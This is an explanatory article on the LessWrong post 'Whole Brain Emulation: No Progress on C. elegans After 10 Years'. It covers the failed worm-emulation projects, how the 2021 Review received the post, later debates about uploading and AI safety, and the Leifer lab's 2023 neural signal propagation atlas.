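# "No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years": how the LessWrong post was received and whether its verdict still holds

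## What the post claimed and what counts as emulating a worm

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm about a millimetre long. Its hermaphrodite form has 302 neurons, few enough that biologists have named every one. In 1986 John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published a map of how those neurons connect, the first connectome of any animal, after more than a decade of tracing cells by hand through electron microscope images. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) counts about 5,000 chemical synapses (where one cell releases a transmitter onto another), 600 gap junctions (direct electrical contacts) and 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle in the map. White's team pieced it together from five animals.

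Whole brain emulation (WBE) is the proposal to measure enough of a brain's structure and activity to reproduce its workings in software. Nobody can try this on a human brain, which has around a hundred billion neurons, so it is hard to tell whether the field is making progress. The worm is an easier test, because a method that could one day emulate a person should first work on the worm's 302 neurons. The worm's wiring has been public since 1986, and computers have been fast enough to simulate that many neurons for at least as long.

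On 1 October 2021, a pseudonymous writer, niconiconi, reported on LessWrong that attempts to emulate the worm *C. elegans* were going badly. Whole brain emulation has a large following on the forum. In *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, their first post there, niconiconi reviewed the literature and asked insiders for information. The post later won a prize in the site's review of that year's posts.

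### The argument

The post starts from an older one, *Whole Brain Emulation: Looking at Progress on C. elegans* (October 2011), in which the programmer Jeff Kaufman listed three projects that had aimed at a complete simulation of the worm. NemaSys, at the University of Oregon around 1997, was meant to include the body, every neuron and all the senses, but the complete simulation was never published. The Perfect C. elegans Project in Japan released an initial report in 1998 and nothing after it. The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University got furthest, around 2004, with a simulated worm that backed away from a poke on the head. Kaufman had expected to find successes, and when he found none he wrote that human emulation looked "a very long way out, probably hundreds of years".

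Two readers then replied that they were working on the problem. Stephen Larson coordinated OpenWorm, a volunteer project to build an open-source model of the whole animal. David Dalrymple (davidad on the forum) was starting a project at MIT, soon named Nemaload, to collect the data that the connectome lacks. Their replies made the outlook much brighter, and niconiconi's post is in effect a follow-up on them. niconiconi reported that, ten years later, neither project had produced a simulation that behaves like a worm. Because twenty-five years of failure had become thirty-five, niconiconi closed by quoting Kaufman's pessimistic 2011 paragraph as still true.

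So the evidence for "no progress" was mostly the fate of two projects, and it matters a good deal why each one stalled.

### Nemaload and OpenWorm

Dalrymple justified Nemaload by arguing that a connectome is much less informative than people assume. He compared it to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols erased and only the wires left. He planned to get the missing information from living worms with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified neurons on or off. An automated rig would disturb single neurons thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded, while a statistical model selected the most informative disturbance to try next.

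Dalrymple expected to finish in two or three years. When the writer gwern asked for a prediction to register on PredictionBook, a site for recording forecasts, Dalrymple gave a 76% chance that "a complete functional simulation of the C. elegans nervous system" would exist by 8 June 2014, and 99.8% by 1 January 2020. Another commenter objected that the remaining 0.2% barely covered the chance of civilisation collapsing in the meantime. Dalrymple replied that he had assigned 0.04% to some event disrupting neuroscience and 0.16% to the worm being so hard to simulate that it took eight years. He agreed that this was probably the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long one's own projects will take, and added that knowing about the fallacy does not make it go away.

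Both forecasts failed. The 2011 thread links to their PredictionBook entries, and a later comment there notes that both turned out wrong, so the 2021 post is mistaken in saying that nobody registered them. In the same thread, gwern asked how anyone would judge whether a simulation was "complete" or "functional". Dalrymple declined to write a procedure because his own test was whether the result satisfied him. The numbers are so lopsided that this vagueness doesn't affect the score, but it left the field without an agreed test for when the work is finished.

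According to the post, Dalrymple left the project in 2012, but OpenWorm's history page dates Nemaload from September 2011 to October 2013. Project Nemaload's code repository, which gives the project's aim as "uploading" nematodes, shows regular work until November 2013 and a last change in April 2014. The surviving code consists of tools, such as a display for a light-field microscope and code to extract the worm's posture from images.

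OpenWorm instead built the model first, leaving room for data that might come later. By late 2011 it had described the structure of all 302 neurons in NeuroML, a standard language for neuron models. *The OpenWorm Project* (2015) set two long-term goals: behaviour statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real worms, and a faithful biological model underlying it. That year Larson told CNN that the project was "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" there.

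OpenWorm is still active. In May, Larson (2026) announced in *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* that White, who mapped the worm's connectome, had given the project its largest single gift. But OpenWorm's February 2026 roadmap shows how much work remains. The working model has 302 identical neurons and 95 muscles, which drive a soft body of about 100,000 simulated particles. A standard run simulates 15 milliseconds. Signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot sense anything. OpenWorm reports that the model's crawling speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of real worms', but it lists the tool meant to check such figures automatically as broken. The roadmap leaves distinct neuron types and a sense of touch to later phases.

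### Why the wiring is not enough

The clearest account of the technical obstacle is a second post by Kaufman, *We Haven't Uploaded Worms* (2014). He wrote it after news stories announced that scientists had uploaded a worm, when what they had was a wheeled robot with a controller modelled on the worm's wiring. In the simplest textbook model, neuron $j$ fires when

$$\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i > \theta_j$$

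Here $x_i$ is 1 if neuron $i$ is firing and 0 otherwise, $w_{ij}$ is the synaptic weight from $i$ to $j$ (positive if $i$ excites $j$, negative if it inhibits), and $\theta_j$ is the threshold. A connectome shows which of the $w_{ij}$ are zero, but not the size or sign of the others or any of the thresholds, and nobody had a way to measure these values in a living worm.

Modellers therefore had to guess the weights. The Hiroshima group used a genetic algorithm, which breeds and selects random settings until some give the right behaviour. Timothy Busbice, who built the robot, seems to have set every weight to +1 or −1. Neither method draws much on the actual worm. A great many settings of several thousand weights will make a simulated animal back away from a poke, so finding one is weak evidence that it matches the real worm's.

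Learning makes emulation harder. A worm can learn to associate a certain temperature with food and then seek that temperature out. It does this without growing new neurons or connections, so Kaufman reasoned that it must be changing its weights. Every simulation he knew of kept the weights fixed. A model that could learn would need both the present weights and the rule by which experience changes them, and that rule was unknown too.

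Several commenters pointed out that even this understates the gap. Only a few worm neurons are thought to fire in the all-or-nothing way that the formula assumes, while the rest vary their signals smoothly. The effect of a synapse also depends on its recent history, and neurons influence one another through molecules released away from synapses.

People already disagreed in 2011 about whether to build models while so little was known. Kaufman had written to Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist interested in emulation, and published the reply in a revised version of his survey, *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* (2011). Hayworth reported that David Hall, a curator of the worm's anatomical data, advised against spending time on simulating the worm from the existing datasets, because they didn't even show whether many synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Hayworth thought that a well-studied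 piece of mammalian nervous tissue, such as the retina, might be easier despite its size. Larson replied that the retina had no connectome at all then, and that a simulation with labelled gaps shows experimenters which measurements to make next. Hall's advice looks better in hindsight as a forecast of what OpenWorm could achieve, though Larson's point about the retina still seems right.

### Simulation, emulation, upload

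The commenter J Thomas Moros complained that the post conflated simulating a worm with uploading one. To upload a worm, he wrote, you have to read the weights, thresholds and perhaps other details out of an individual animal. His complaint is fair, and distinguishing the problems clearly takes three terms.

Zanichelli and colleagues, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, define a *simulation* as a model that matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing the internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. They treat accuracy separately, so an emulation can be inaccurate. An *upload*, in the sense Moros needed, is an emulation of one particular animal, including what that animal has learned.

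The Hiroshima worm is a simulation of one reflex. A model with correctly measured average weights for the species would be an emulation of a generic worm, but not an upload of any individual worm. Niconiconi's title refers to emulation and the text to a failure to "upload" a nematode, while the disappointment with OpenWorm concerned only lifelike behaviour. None of the three had been achieved in 2021, so mixing them did not make the post wrong. But it made it hard to say what would count as progress, because a laboratory could get much closer to an emulation without getting any closer to an upload.

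Another commenter asked how you would check a perfect worm simulation if someone posted a link to one. The commenter pointed out that an emulated person could at least talk, and asked whether the worm would wiggle in some recognisable way.

Kaufman's 2014 post proposes a test, which niconiconi added to the 2021 post in its first update. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond to the same stimulus in opposite ways, for example by teaching one group that a warm patch means food and the other that it means no food. They would then scan worms from both groups, build a model from each scan, and present the simulated stimulus to each model. If the first group's models head for the warmth and the second group's avoid it, the scans have captured something the animals learned.

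The design works because the two groups share a wiring diagram. A generic model, however lifelike, gives the same response for every worm and so cannot tell the groups apart. Kaufman also wanted the models to learn in their simulated world as real worms do. This is a separate requirement, because someone could read a worm's current weights correctly without knowing how they change. The training half of the experiment is feasible. A commenter cited work in which worms trained to respond to a smell still remembered it after being frozen and revived.

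Passing this test would prove less than it might seem, however. If training leaves one conspicuous trace in one known cell, an experimenter could check for that trace, change one setting in an otherwise generic model, and get the right answer for both groups. A convincing test would teach the worms many different things and not tell the model-builders which worm had learned what. Kaufman claimed only that success "would be good progress".

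### What the insiders said

The request for information brought responses. Niconiconi's first update included Kaufman's test and a remark by Dalrymple that with $1 million of seed money he would not have had to cancel his project when he did. The second pointed to a second-hand account of a 2020 talk whose speaker blamed technical limits and a lack of interest in the technology that would remove them. The third directed readers to the comments, where Dalrymple had commented within a week of the post.

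Dalrymple wrote that Nemaload had received on the order of $10,000 from Google co-founder Larry Page and then on the order of $100,000 from investor Peter Thiel. The full budget was on the order of $1 million, and Thiel lost interest before the end. Dalrymple admitted that he had been overconfident about how easy the project would be, and even more overconfident that others would continue it. He thought there was very little work anywhere from 2014 to 2017 towards a machine for uploading worms. Occasionally an undergraduate on a summer internship would look into it for a month, and he guessed that this made up 3 to 8% of the world's total effort.

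He gave three reasons why academics stayed away:

- A career scientist wants a project that advances one narrow speciality. Nemaload needed advances in at least six, from worm genetics and optics to computer vision and automated experimental design.
- The result would have explained little. Uploading worms with different learned behaviours would show that neural dynamics somehow encode what an animal learns, which most neuroscientists already believe. Partial results were worth still less, because anyone studying a single circuit had cheaper ways to do it.
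- It led to no medicine. The worm is nobody's preferred model of a human brain disorder, and optical tricks that rely on a transparent animal will not carry over to one with a skull.

The first reason had weakened since about 2018, he added, and imaging of the whole worm nervous system had made serious progress. What he could not find was a publication that combined such imaging with controlled stimulation of single cells, which he considered necessary for a working model. (Andrew Leifer's laboratory published one in 2023.)

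He is explaining his own failed forecast, so he would naturally prefer to blame neglect rather than difficulty. Later accounts partly support him. Zanichelli and colleagues blame the immature technology of the time, including the trouble of tracking neurons in an animal that constantly bends. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* (2025), an essay by a researcher in the field, calls it a problem of timing. On that view, a full $1 million in 2012 would have kept Nemaload going but might not have produced an emulated worm. Difficulty can also lead to neglect, because funders tend to drop a project that needs six immature technologies at once.

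The commenter delton137 offered a different correction, saying that progress from connectome to simulation had been very small rather than nil. delton137 cited a project at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, apparently done by summer interns. They used a crude rule that set each weight in proportion to the number of synapses between two neurons, and a spiking neuron model that probably does not suit the worm. Their simulated worm still reversed when it bumped into a wall.

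Niconiconi took this well, and later conceded that the original research was incomplete because niconiconi had missed the 2014 post and the account of the 2020 talk, even though both were on LessWrong.

### From worms to people

The post concluded from the lack of an emulated worm that human uploads were "hundreds of years" away, and this drew the sharpest objection. One commenter imagined a poorly funded laboratory that promised in 1970 to land a rocket on its tail by 1980 and failed. Airliners had been landing automatically since 1964, and SpaceX landed its booster in 2015, so the commenter argued that it would have been wrong in 1980 to predict a delay of centuries. The same commenter thought the worm needed very little computing power, about three billion operations a second, when small off-the-shelf boards could do more than 200 trillion. In the commenter's view, the work had lacked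 a hundred people and a budget of millions. Niconiconi agreed that funding was a major factor. Someone else pointed out that an experimental rocket, the DC-X, had landed upright in 1993 on a budget of $60 million, which corrects the commenter's dates but if anything supports the argument.

Kaufman had defended the estimate against a similar challenge in 2011. He reasoned that emulating the worm had taken 25 years so far and might take ten more. The worm seemed to need perhaps a hundredth of the discovery and innovation that a person would, and early success might attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold. He therefore estimated (100/10) × (25 + 10), or about 350 years, for a person, with "very wide error bars". A reader brought up the Human Genome Project, where most of the work had gone into developing methods and the sequencing then went quickly. Kaufman replied that the methods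 for a worm would be only about 1% of those for a person. Worms are transparent and thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell, they have few inputs and outputs, their wiring does not change, and they do not learn much. He granted that this was not strong evidence.

The result of Kaufman's formula depends almost entirely on the hundredth, which is a guess. Another commenter in the same thread thought the main difficulty lay inside individual cells, in which case anyone who emulates the worm would already be close to emulating larger brains. With a tenth instead of a hundredth, the formula gives 35 years.

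Kaufman had lowered the figure by 2 November 2011, when *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes* appeared. He counted 15 years of past work instead of 25 and got 250 years, but concluded only, "I don't think we'll be uploading anyone in this century." The 2021 post quotes the October version, with its estimate of hundreds of years. It does not mention that in November Kaufman also expected a simulated worm in about ten years, a period that ended a month after niconiconi posted.

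## How the 2021 Review and later debates treated the post

The post did far better on LessWrong than its author, niconiconi, had expected. The moderator Ruby curated it on 4 October 2021, three days after it appeared, meaning the site's editors picked it for the front page. niconiconi later recalled that it got a hundred upvotes within days and that people used it as reading material at offline meetups. Its score has since passed 220.

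LessWrong users judged the post again more than a year later, in the site's annual review, where they vote on which posts from an earlier year have lasting value. The review of 2021's posts ran from December 2022 to February 2023.

### The vote and the prize

Users first nominated posts through a preliminary vote. According to *The 2021 Review Phase*, which announced the next stage, a nominated post then needed at least one written review to reach the final ballot. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023) reports that users nominated 452 posts but reviewed only 149 of them, and that 238 people voted in all. niconiconi's post came 46th, though it appears as number 45 because the published list starts at 0.

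The organiser, who posts as Raemon, announced the prize money in *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023). Raemon ranked the posts mainly by a weighted score that tripled the votes of users with at least 1,000 karma, the site's reputation points. Two posts won $800 each, eight won $600 each and seventeen won $400 each. Another thirty, including niconiconi's, received honourable mentions. These earned $100 each, except for one that Raemon had written.

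Raemon called the cutoff for this last group the most arbitrary, and in some edge cases it depended on a personal guess about a post's importance. Raemon also refused to give any money to *Elephant seal 2*, which finished eight places above niconiconi's post, jokingly claiming dictatorial powers. The ranking shows that a fair number of users valued the worm post, but it is too rough to show much more.

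### What the reviewers judged

Two people reviewed the post, but only one did so before the vote. That review, by the user jp on 23 December 2022, was therefore enough to get the post onto the ballot. jp thought the post was a great dive into how one research field had fared and how technologically optimistic projects tend to go. In jp's view, the first version was good, and the post became great once niconiconi publicly changed their mind and revised the text as new information came in.

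jp was less sure that it belonged in the planned book of the year's best posts, which needed more general material on rationality. So jp gave it +1 for the book and +9 for what the site should have more of, and suggested +4 as a possible compromise. Voters could rate a post as roughly "good", "important" or "extremely important", and jp's three numbers seem to match those levels. The distance between +1 and +9 is therefore almost the whole positive range, and it depended entirely on which question jp took the vote to be asking.

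Neither question was whether the post was right, although the Review's organisers also asked for new facts and for rebuttals of a post's key arguments, and paid for them. The user 1a3orn got $150 for reviewing their own post on a game-playing AI system, particularly for grading its conclusions and predictions, and another user got $100 for finding a possible error in the same post. Nobody checked the worm post this way. No reviewer asked whether the experiments that Dalrymple had found missing in 2021 had since been done, or caught the mistake about PredictionBook, which is still in the text. The Review rewarded a useful question and an author who took correction well. The prize is weak evidence for "no progress" and does not mean that LessWrong confirmed the verdict.

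niconiconi's own review came on 2 March 2023, a month after the results, so it cannot have influenced them. In it, niconiconi described the post as a check of the literature and a request for information, and said that it was never meant as an exercise in forecasting. More patience with the initial research would have been in order, niconiconi added, had it been clear that so many people would read the post that way.

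This describes most of the post fairly, but not its ending, where niconiconi adopted Kaufman's estimate that human emulation was probably hundreds of years away, which is a forecast even though it was borrowed. The review also mistakenly names Kaufman as the lead researcher of one of the projects, apparently meaning Dalrymple. It says a reviewer found the post inadequate as world modelling (building a general picture of how things work), but that reviewer, jp, had counted the post's model of optimistic projects among its strengths and had only wanted more general material in the book.

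### Who links to the post, and why

The page for *Whole Brain Emulation* on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the forum, lists fifteen later links to it, though that total is less impressive than it looks. Two of the links announce the Review's results and prizes, and two more are copies of the same December 2021 survey of AI safety research and charities. Four are comments, and the latest entry, *Synthetic Neuroscience* (March 2025), had a score of two.

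Linking to the post also doesn't mean that a writer has given up on emulation. Two of the linking posts from 2022 are titled *Rationalist Should Win. Not Dying with Dignity and Funding WBE* and *Digital people could make AI safer*, and neither sounds pessimistic about emulation. Someone seeking money for emulation research could easily cite Nemaload, which stalled partly because its money ran out.

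One of the four comments is by Dalrymple. Writing as davidad (2012), he had posted a lecture in *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience* on his plan to upload a worm, which he then meant to be his doctoral thesis at Harvard. He returned to that thread in December 2021, when another user, Wei Dai, suggested it. He wrote that he might do a proper retrospective on Nemaload at some point, "but not today", and linked to his comments on niconiconi's post in the meantime. So the post had become the place to look for the project's history, even for readers who disagreed with its conclusion.

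Steven Byrnes (2023) makes the most substantial use of the verdict as evidence, in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. Byrnes, who studies the brain with future AI safety in mind, was replying to a discussion from the day before, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), about a much more ambitious plan to upload humans. He distinguished two routes to uploading. In the first, researchers measure how each neuron turns inputs into outputs and how the neurons connect, then simulate the whole brain without knowing what any part of it is for. In the second, they reverse-engineer the brain by working out what its circuits do and how, then write software that does the same with a particular person's memories loaded into it. Byrnes thinks the first route is close to hopeless, and he gives the worm as one of his eight reasons.

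It is also one of the thinnest. He wrote that, if he understood correctly, nobody could yet reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from its neurons up, admitted that he was "pretty unfamiliar with the details", and sent readers to niconiconi's post and its comments. His other examples carry more of the argument:

- During suckling, a mother's oxytocin neurons fire in synchronised bursts every few minutes, which releases the milk. Physiologists knew exactly what they were trying to explain and could reach these cells unusually easily, and it still took them about twenty years to build a model that produced the bursts. The model needed chemicals that leave the cell through its dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.
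- An animal that feels sick a few hours after eating something new will avoid that food. The neurons involved keep a chemical trace of the taste for up to eight hours, so an experimenter who assumes that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds will collect data that make no sense.
- A cluster of some thirty neurons drives part of a lobster's digestive system. Its wiring is known, and after decades of recording and modelling nobody can fully explain how it works. Byrnes took this from a book, *The Idea of the Brain*, and warned that he had not checked it.

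The lobster is a better example for Byrnes's purpose than the worm. Specialists have worked on the lobster circuit for decades, so nobody can say that hardly anyone has tried, as Dalrymple could of the worm. The worm is also a weaker example because the route Byrnes doubts begins with measurements of every neuron's response. None of the projects niconiconi described had those measurements, so their failure is little evidence of what would happen with them.

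Byrnes did not draw niconiconi's conclusion either. In the comments on *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, a commenter inferred from the worm example that human emulation must be far off. Byrnes replied that the inference was less of a "slam dunk" than the commenter thought, pointing out that Dalrymple had worked on the worm problem himself and was still hopeful about a human upload.

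A similar exchange had taken place in April of that year under Byrnes's *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), a post in favour of faster brain mapping. Byrnes had written that it was "not crazy" to hope for a complete map of a human brain's connections in the 2030s. A reader who had gathered from niconiconi's post that all this was very difficult asked how to reconcile the two posts. The reader suggested that the worm's problem was simulating a brain from its connectome, while Byrnes was talking about obtaining the connectome. Byrnes agreed and added that in some ways a human might even be easier to emulate than a worm, "as crazy as it sounds".

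Byrnes's view of the brain suggests how that could be true. He believes that the human cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm over a huge area, so someone who understood the algorithm could apply that understanding throughout the cortex. If most of the worm's 302 neurons have their own specialized jobs, understanding one would reveal much less about the others. This is speculative, and the human brain also has a great many specialized circuits outside the cortex.

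In 2012, Wei Dai asked whether a successful worm upload would give an upper limit on the computing power needed for a human one, by scaling up the number of neurons or synapses. Dalrymple expected sceptics to reply that worm neurons don't produce spikes, or that he had not modelled learning. He thought the figures would still carry over to humans to within a factor of ten or a hundred. But differences between worms and people large enough to discount a success would also discount a failure, and nobody in these debates has explained why only one of the two should count as evidence about humans.

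One commenter under Byrnes's November post accepted his pessimism but suggested skipping the biology if modelling every receptor is too complex. The commenter proposed covering a laboratory with cameras and sensors, recording everything a mouse does, and training an artificial neural network to control a virtual mouse in the same way. The result, which the commenter called a "functional upload", might copy an individual animal's behaviour very well, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

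### The same argument without the post

People were drawing conclusions about human minds from the worm before niconiconi's post, and many who do so now don't mention it. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, describes a stock objection in which critics say that the worm's wiring has been available since 1986 but there is still no convincing digital worm, and ask how anyone can hope to emulate something bigger.

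In their 2025 essay *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn and Cogburn make a philosophical version of the argument and go much further than niconiconi did. They treat the worm as the best argument against uploading. They say its known wiring is the same in every animal, with "no hidden variables", so if structure were enough to reproduce its behaviour, somebody would have done it. They conclude that simulating a human being and building human-level artificial intelligence are both almost certainly impossible, because human intelligence depends on the body and its surroundings as much as the worm's behaviour does.

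The essay undermines its own premise. A few paragraphs later, the writers list what modellers don't know about the worm, including the calcium signals inside its cells and the chemical environment of its nervous system. This missing data could explain the failures, and the essay offers no way to distinguish that explanation from the deeper one, that minds cannot run on computers. Its conclusion about artificial intelligence is even weaker, because AI developers do not copy nervous systems, and their systems have become very capable without anybody emulating a worm.

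Asterisk's 2025 essay tells almost the same story as niconiconi's post but reaches the opposite conclusion. *Scientists are close to simulating a worm brain* (Toohey, 2025) reports that the essay's author is Michael Skuhersky, whom Dalrymple had mentioned in the 2021 comments as a student working on the problem. Skuhersky does not name niconiconi's post, but he covers the same failed projects and quotes the same 2011 comment, in which Dalrymple said he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He agrees that the field got stuck, and blames its instruments. Researchers usually measured a neuron's electrical properties by attaching an electrode to it by hand, which is feasible for only about three neurons at once. Microscopes can now follow activity throughout the worm's brain, and he thinks that recordings from thousands of worms would let software work out the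 missing values. This is his own research programme, so he has a strong motive to be optimistic about it.

Skuhersky also argues that the worm is worth studying whether or not it resembles a human. Light penetrates only about three quarters of a millimetre into living tissue, so researchers can watch a whole brain only if it is very small, like that of a worm, fly or larval zebrafish. To emulate anything larger, they will have to infer activity from structure, and they can only learn to do this on an animal in which they can see both.

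### Whether slow progress is good news

Josh Jacobson commented on niconiconi's post that the lack of progress "may be a quite good thing". This puzzled niconiconi, who remembered LessWrong in the 2010s as a place for all kinds of conversations about transhumanism and asked whether the culture had since shifted towards AI safety.

The concern that brain research might bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer was older than niconiconi supposed. Many people on the forum fear that AGI, roughly AI that can do original scientific work by itself, will kill everyone if it arrives before anybody knows how to make it safe. Someone raised this with Dalrymple in 2012, in the first exchange under his lecture. He replied that he valued technological progress for its own sake and was "just not worried about AI risk". He also reported that Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had approved the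 worm project as "just cool science, at least for now". Dalrymple has since marked his comments from that argument as no longer endorsed.

The case for wanting emulation sooner is also about safety. People would have a fairly good idea of what an emulated human would be like. Byrnes imagines a file that perfectly reproduces one clever and kind adult and breaks if anyone tampers with it. Its owners could run many copies at high speed and give them as long as they needed to work out how to build safe AGI. A reader of his connectomics post added that a future AI could study an emulation to learn what humans value, even if the emulation ran too slowly for any other use.

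Byrnes doesn't believe anyone can make such a file. He expects a working emulation to come only from reverse engineering, and people who understand a brain that well can also alter it. They could give it a cortex ten times larger, or replace its human drives with a wish to maximise a company's share price. They could also build an AGI from the same principles without copying any particular person, and he thinks somebody probably would before the first emulation was ready. Even if emulations came first, he expects their lead to last a couple of years at most.

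This leads him to ask which part of neuroscience to speed up, which is a more useful question than whether progress in general is good. He wants researchers to take as long as possible to work out the cortex's learning algorithm, because an AGI developer would want to copy it. He wants faster progress on the hypothalamus and brainstem, where he thinks the social instincts behind human kindness originate, because developers may one day want to give a machine something similar. He favours faster mapping of the brain's wiring because it would help a great deal with the hypothalamus and brainstem but only slightly with the learning algorithm, since a map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, not how it learned it.

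On this reasoning, Jacobson's remark hardly applies to the worm itself, which has no cortex. A model of its 302 neurons would give an AGI developer very little to copy. Any risk would be indirect, because success with the worm would attract money and people to work on larger brains. Supporters of emulation hope for that same effect. Luke Muehlhauser, commenting as lukeprog in davidad's 2012 thread, saw another benefit in the information alone, because an estimate of the computing power that emulation requires would help people decide which technologies to speed up.

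One commenter on Byrnes's November post objected to emulation on other grounds, fearing that people would use it to create and torture digital minds without limit. Byrnes granted that a sadist could do this, but ranked it low among likely causes of mass suffering, because most emulations would presumably do paid work and would do it better if they felt well.

Others doubted that emulation would arrive in time to matter. A software engineer from the Princeton laboratory that led the mapping of the adult fruit fly's brain commented on the connectomics post that AGI would come by other means well before whole brain emulation. Byrnes was also pessimistic about getting emulation first, though he did not expect the language models of 2023 to become AGI. Language models have improved rapidly since then, which makes the engineer's view more plausible and weakens both sides of the dispute. If AGI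 doesn't depend on brain research, a stalled worm project gives the world very little extra time, and a successful one is unlikely to lead to a human emulation soon enough to help.

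## Measuring how signals travel through the worm's brain

In October 2021 Dalrymple could not find a publication that combined imaging of the worm's whole nervous system with controlled stimulation of single cells. Ten months later, four researchers in Andrew Leifer's laboratory at Princeton University posted one, *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2022). They activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, much as Nemaload had planned to do. *Nature* published the final version in November 2023 as *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023).

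### Activating one neuron at a time

The worms came from a strain, TWISP, that the team had engineered to make several extra proteins in every neuron. Two of them, GUR-3 and PRDX-2, activate the neuron in response to purple light. Another, GCaMP6s, glows more brightly as calcium rises in the cell, which happens when the neuron is active. Filming this glow is called calcium imaging. Another set, NeuroPAL, colours the neurons so that a person can identify each one by its colour, size and position. The team needed to identify the cells to combine recordings from different worms and compare them with the connectome. The light-sensitive proteins harm a growing worm, so the team used a drug to switch on their genes late in development.

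The team used plastic beads and a paralysing drug to hold each worm still under the microscope. The worm stayed awake, and its pharynx, the muscular tube it feeds with, kept pumping. A camera captured the whole head twice a second. Every 30 seconds, software picked a neuron, usually at random, and aimed a laser at it for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The laser light was intense enough to activate the proteins only in a spot about the size of one neuron. When the researchers moved the spot four thousandths of a millimetre above or below the neuron, the neuron did not respond. They kept the pulses weak, so that a stimulated neuron reacted about as strongly as worm neurons do to a smell.

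Much of this equipment did not exist when Nemaload began in 2011. The team cites papers from 2013, 2015 and 2021 for the calcium indicator, the light-sensitive proteins and the colour-coding. Dalrymple might have managed with cruder substitutes for some of these, but the dates support the view that Nemaload started too early, as well as having too little money.

### From responses to kernels

Whenever a second neuron responded to the stimulated one, the team fitted a *kernel* to the two recordings. A kernel is a curve that describes how activity in the stimulated neuron turns into activity in the responding neuron over time. If time runs in steps of one second, the relation is

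$$\Delta F_{\text{resp}}(t)=\sum_{s\ge 0} k(s)\,\Delta F_{\text{stim}}(t-s)$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in a neuron's brightness and $k(s)$ is the kernel's value after a delay of $s$ seconds.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the kernel is 0 with no delay, 0.4 after one second, 0.2 after two seconds and 0 from then on. The stimulated neuron is 1.0 brighter than normal in the first second and 0.5 brighter in the next, then returns to normal. The responding neuron's brightness doesn't change in the first second. It is above normal by 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 in the second, by 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the third, and by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in the fourth. If the kernel were negative, the responding neuron would dim instead, meaning that the stimulated neuron inhibits it. The real kernels are smooth curves built from decaying exponentials.

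A kernel therefore contains the sign, strength and timing that a wiring diagram leaves out. But it is not a synaptic weight, because the signal may have passed through other neurons on the way. If neuron A excites B and B excites C, there will be a kernel from A to C even though nothing connects them directly. A model that treated every kernel as a direct connection would count the same signal more than once.

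The team recorded 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, and the recordings include 186 of the head's 188 neurons. The team measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head, between 1 and 59 times each.

Of the measured pairs, 1,310 (6%) showed a significant connection, meaning that a neuron's responses differed reliably from its activity in recordings without stimulation. The team set the threshold so that about 5% of these connections, or roughly 65, would have shown up even without stimulation. It ran a separate test for pairs that are reliably *not* connected, and most pairs passed neither test. The 6% is therefore a minimum, and some of the other pairs may also communicate. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably also an underestimate, since inhibition is only visible when a neuron is already active.

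### Signals outside the wiring

The team then asked how much of this map it could have predicted from the connectome. It built a standard model of the worm's nervous system, using the number of synapses between two neurons as the weight and guessing the sign from the genes that each neuron expresses. It stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the results with those from the real neurons.

Pairs with a strong predicted response tended to have a stronger real one, but the overall agreement was poor. The model's $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have done better. Many neurons with a direct wired connection were reliably unresponsive to each other. When the team adjusted the model's weights and signs to fit the measurements, without adding connections, the agreement improved but stayed poor.

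One reason is that neurons can also communicate without being wired together. They release neuropeptides (small protein-like molecules) and monoamines (such as dopamine) from packets called dense-core vesicles. The molecules drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any neuron with the right receptor. A connectome doesn't show this extrasynaptic signalling. Biologists knew it mainly as a slow influence that makes neurons more or less excitable, so the team expected to see little of it within 30 seconds of a stimulus.

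To find out, the researchers repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation in *unc-31*, a gene these vesicles need to release their contents. The mutants still had many connections, though proportionally fewer than normal worms, and their signals matched the wiring somewhat better.

The clearest case is the neuron RID, which has only a few weak outgoing wired connections. Stimulating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, although the wiring model predicted none. In the mutants these responses shrank or disappeared. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to them depend on single synapses that anatomists have found in only one of four mapped worms.

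The team also searched the whole dataset for pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants. The lack of connection had to be reliable because, with only 18 mutants, a missing response could reflect too little data. The team found 53 pairs that may communicate only outside synapses, and their signals travelled about as fast as the rest. These pairs make up just 4% of the 1,310 connections, but the search would have missed every pair that also communicates through synapses.

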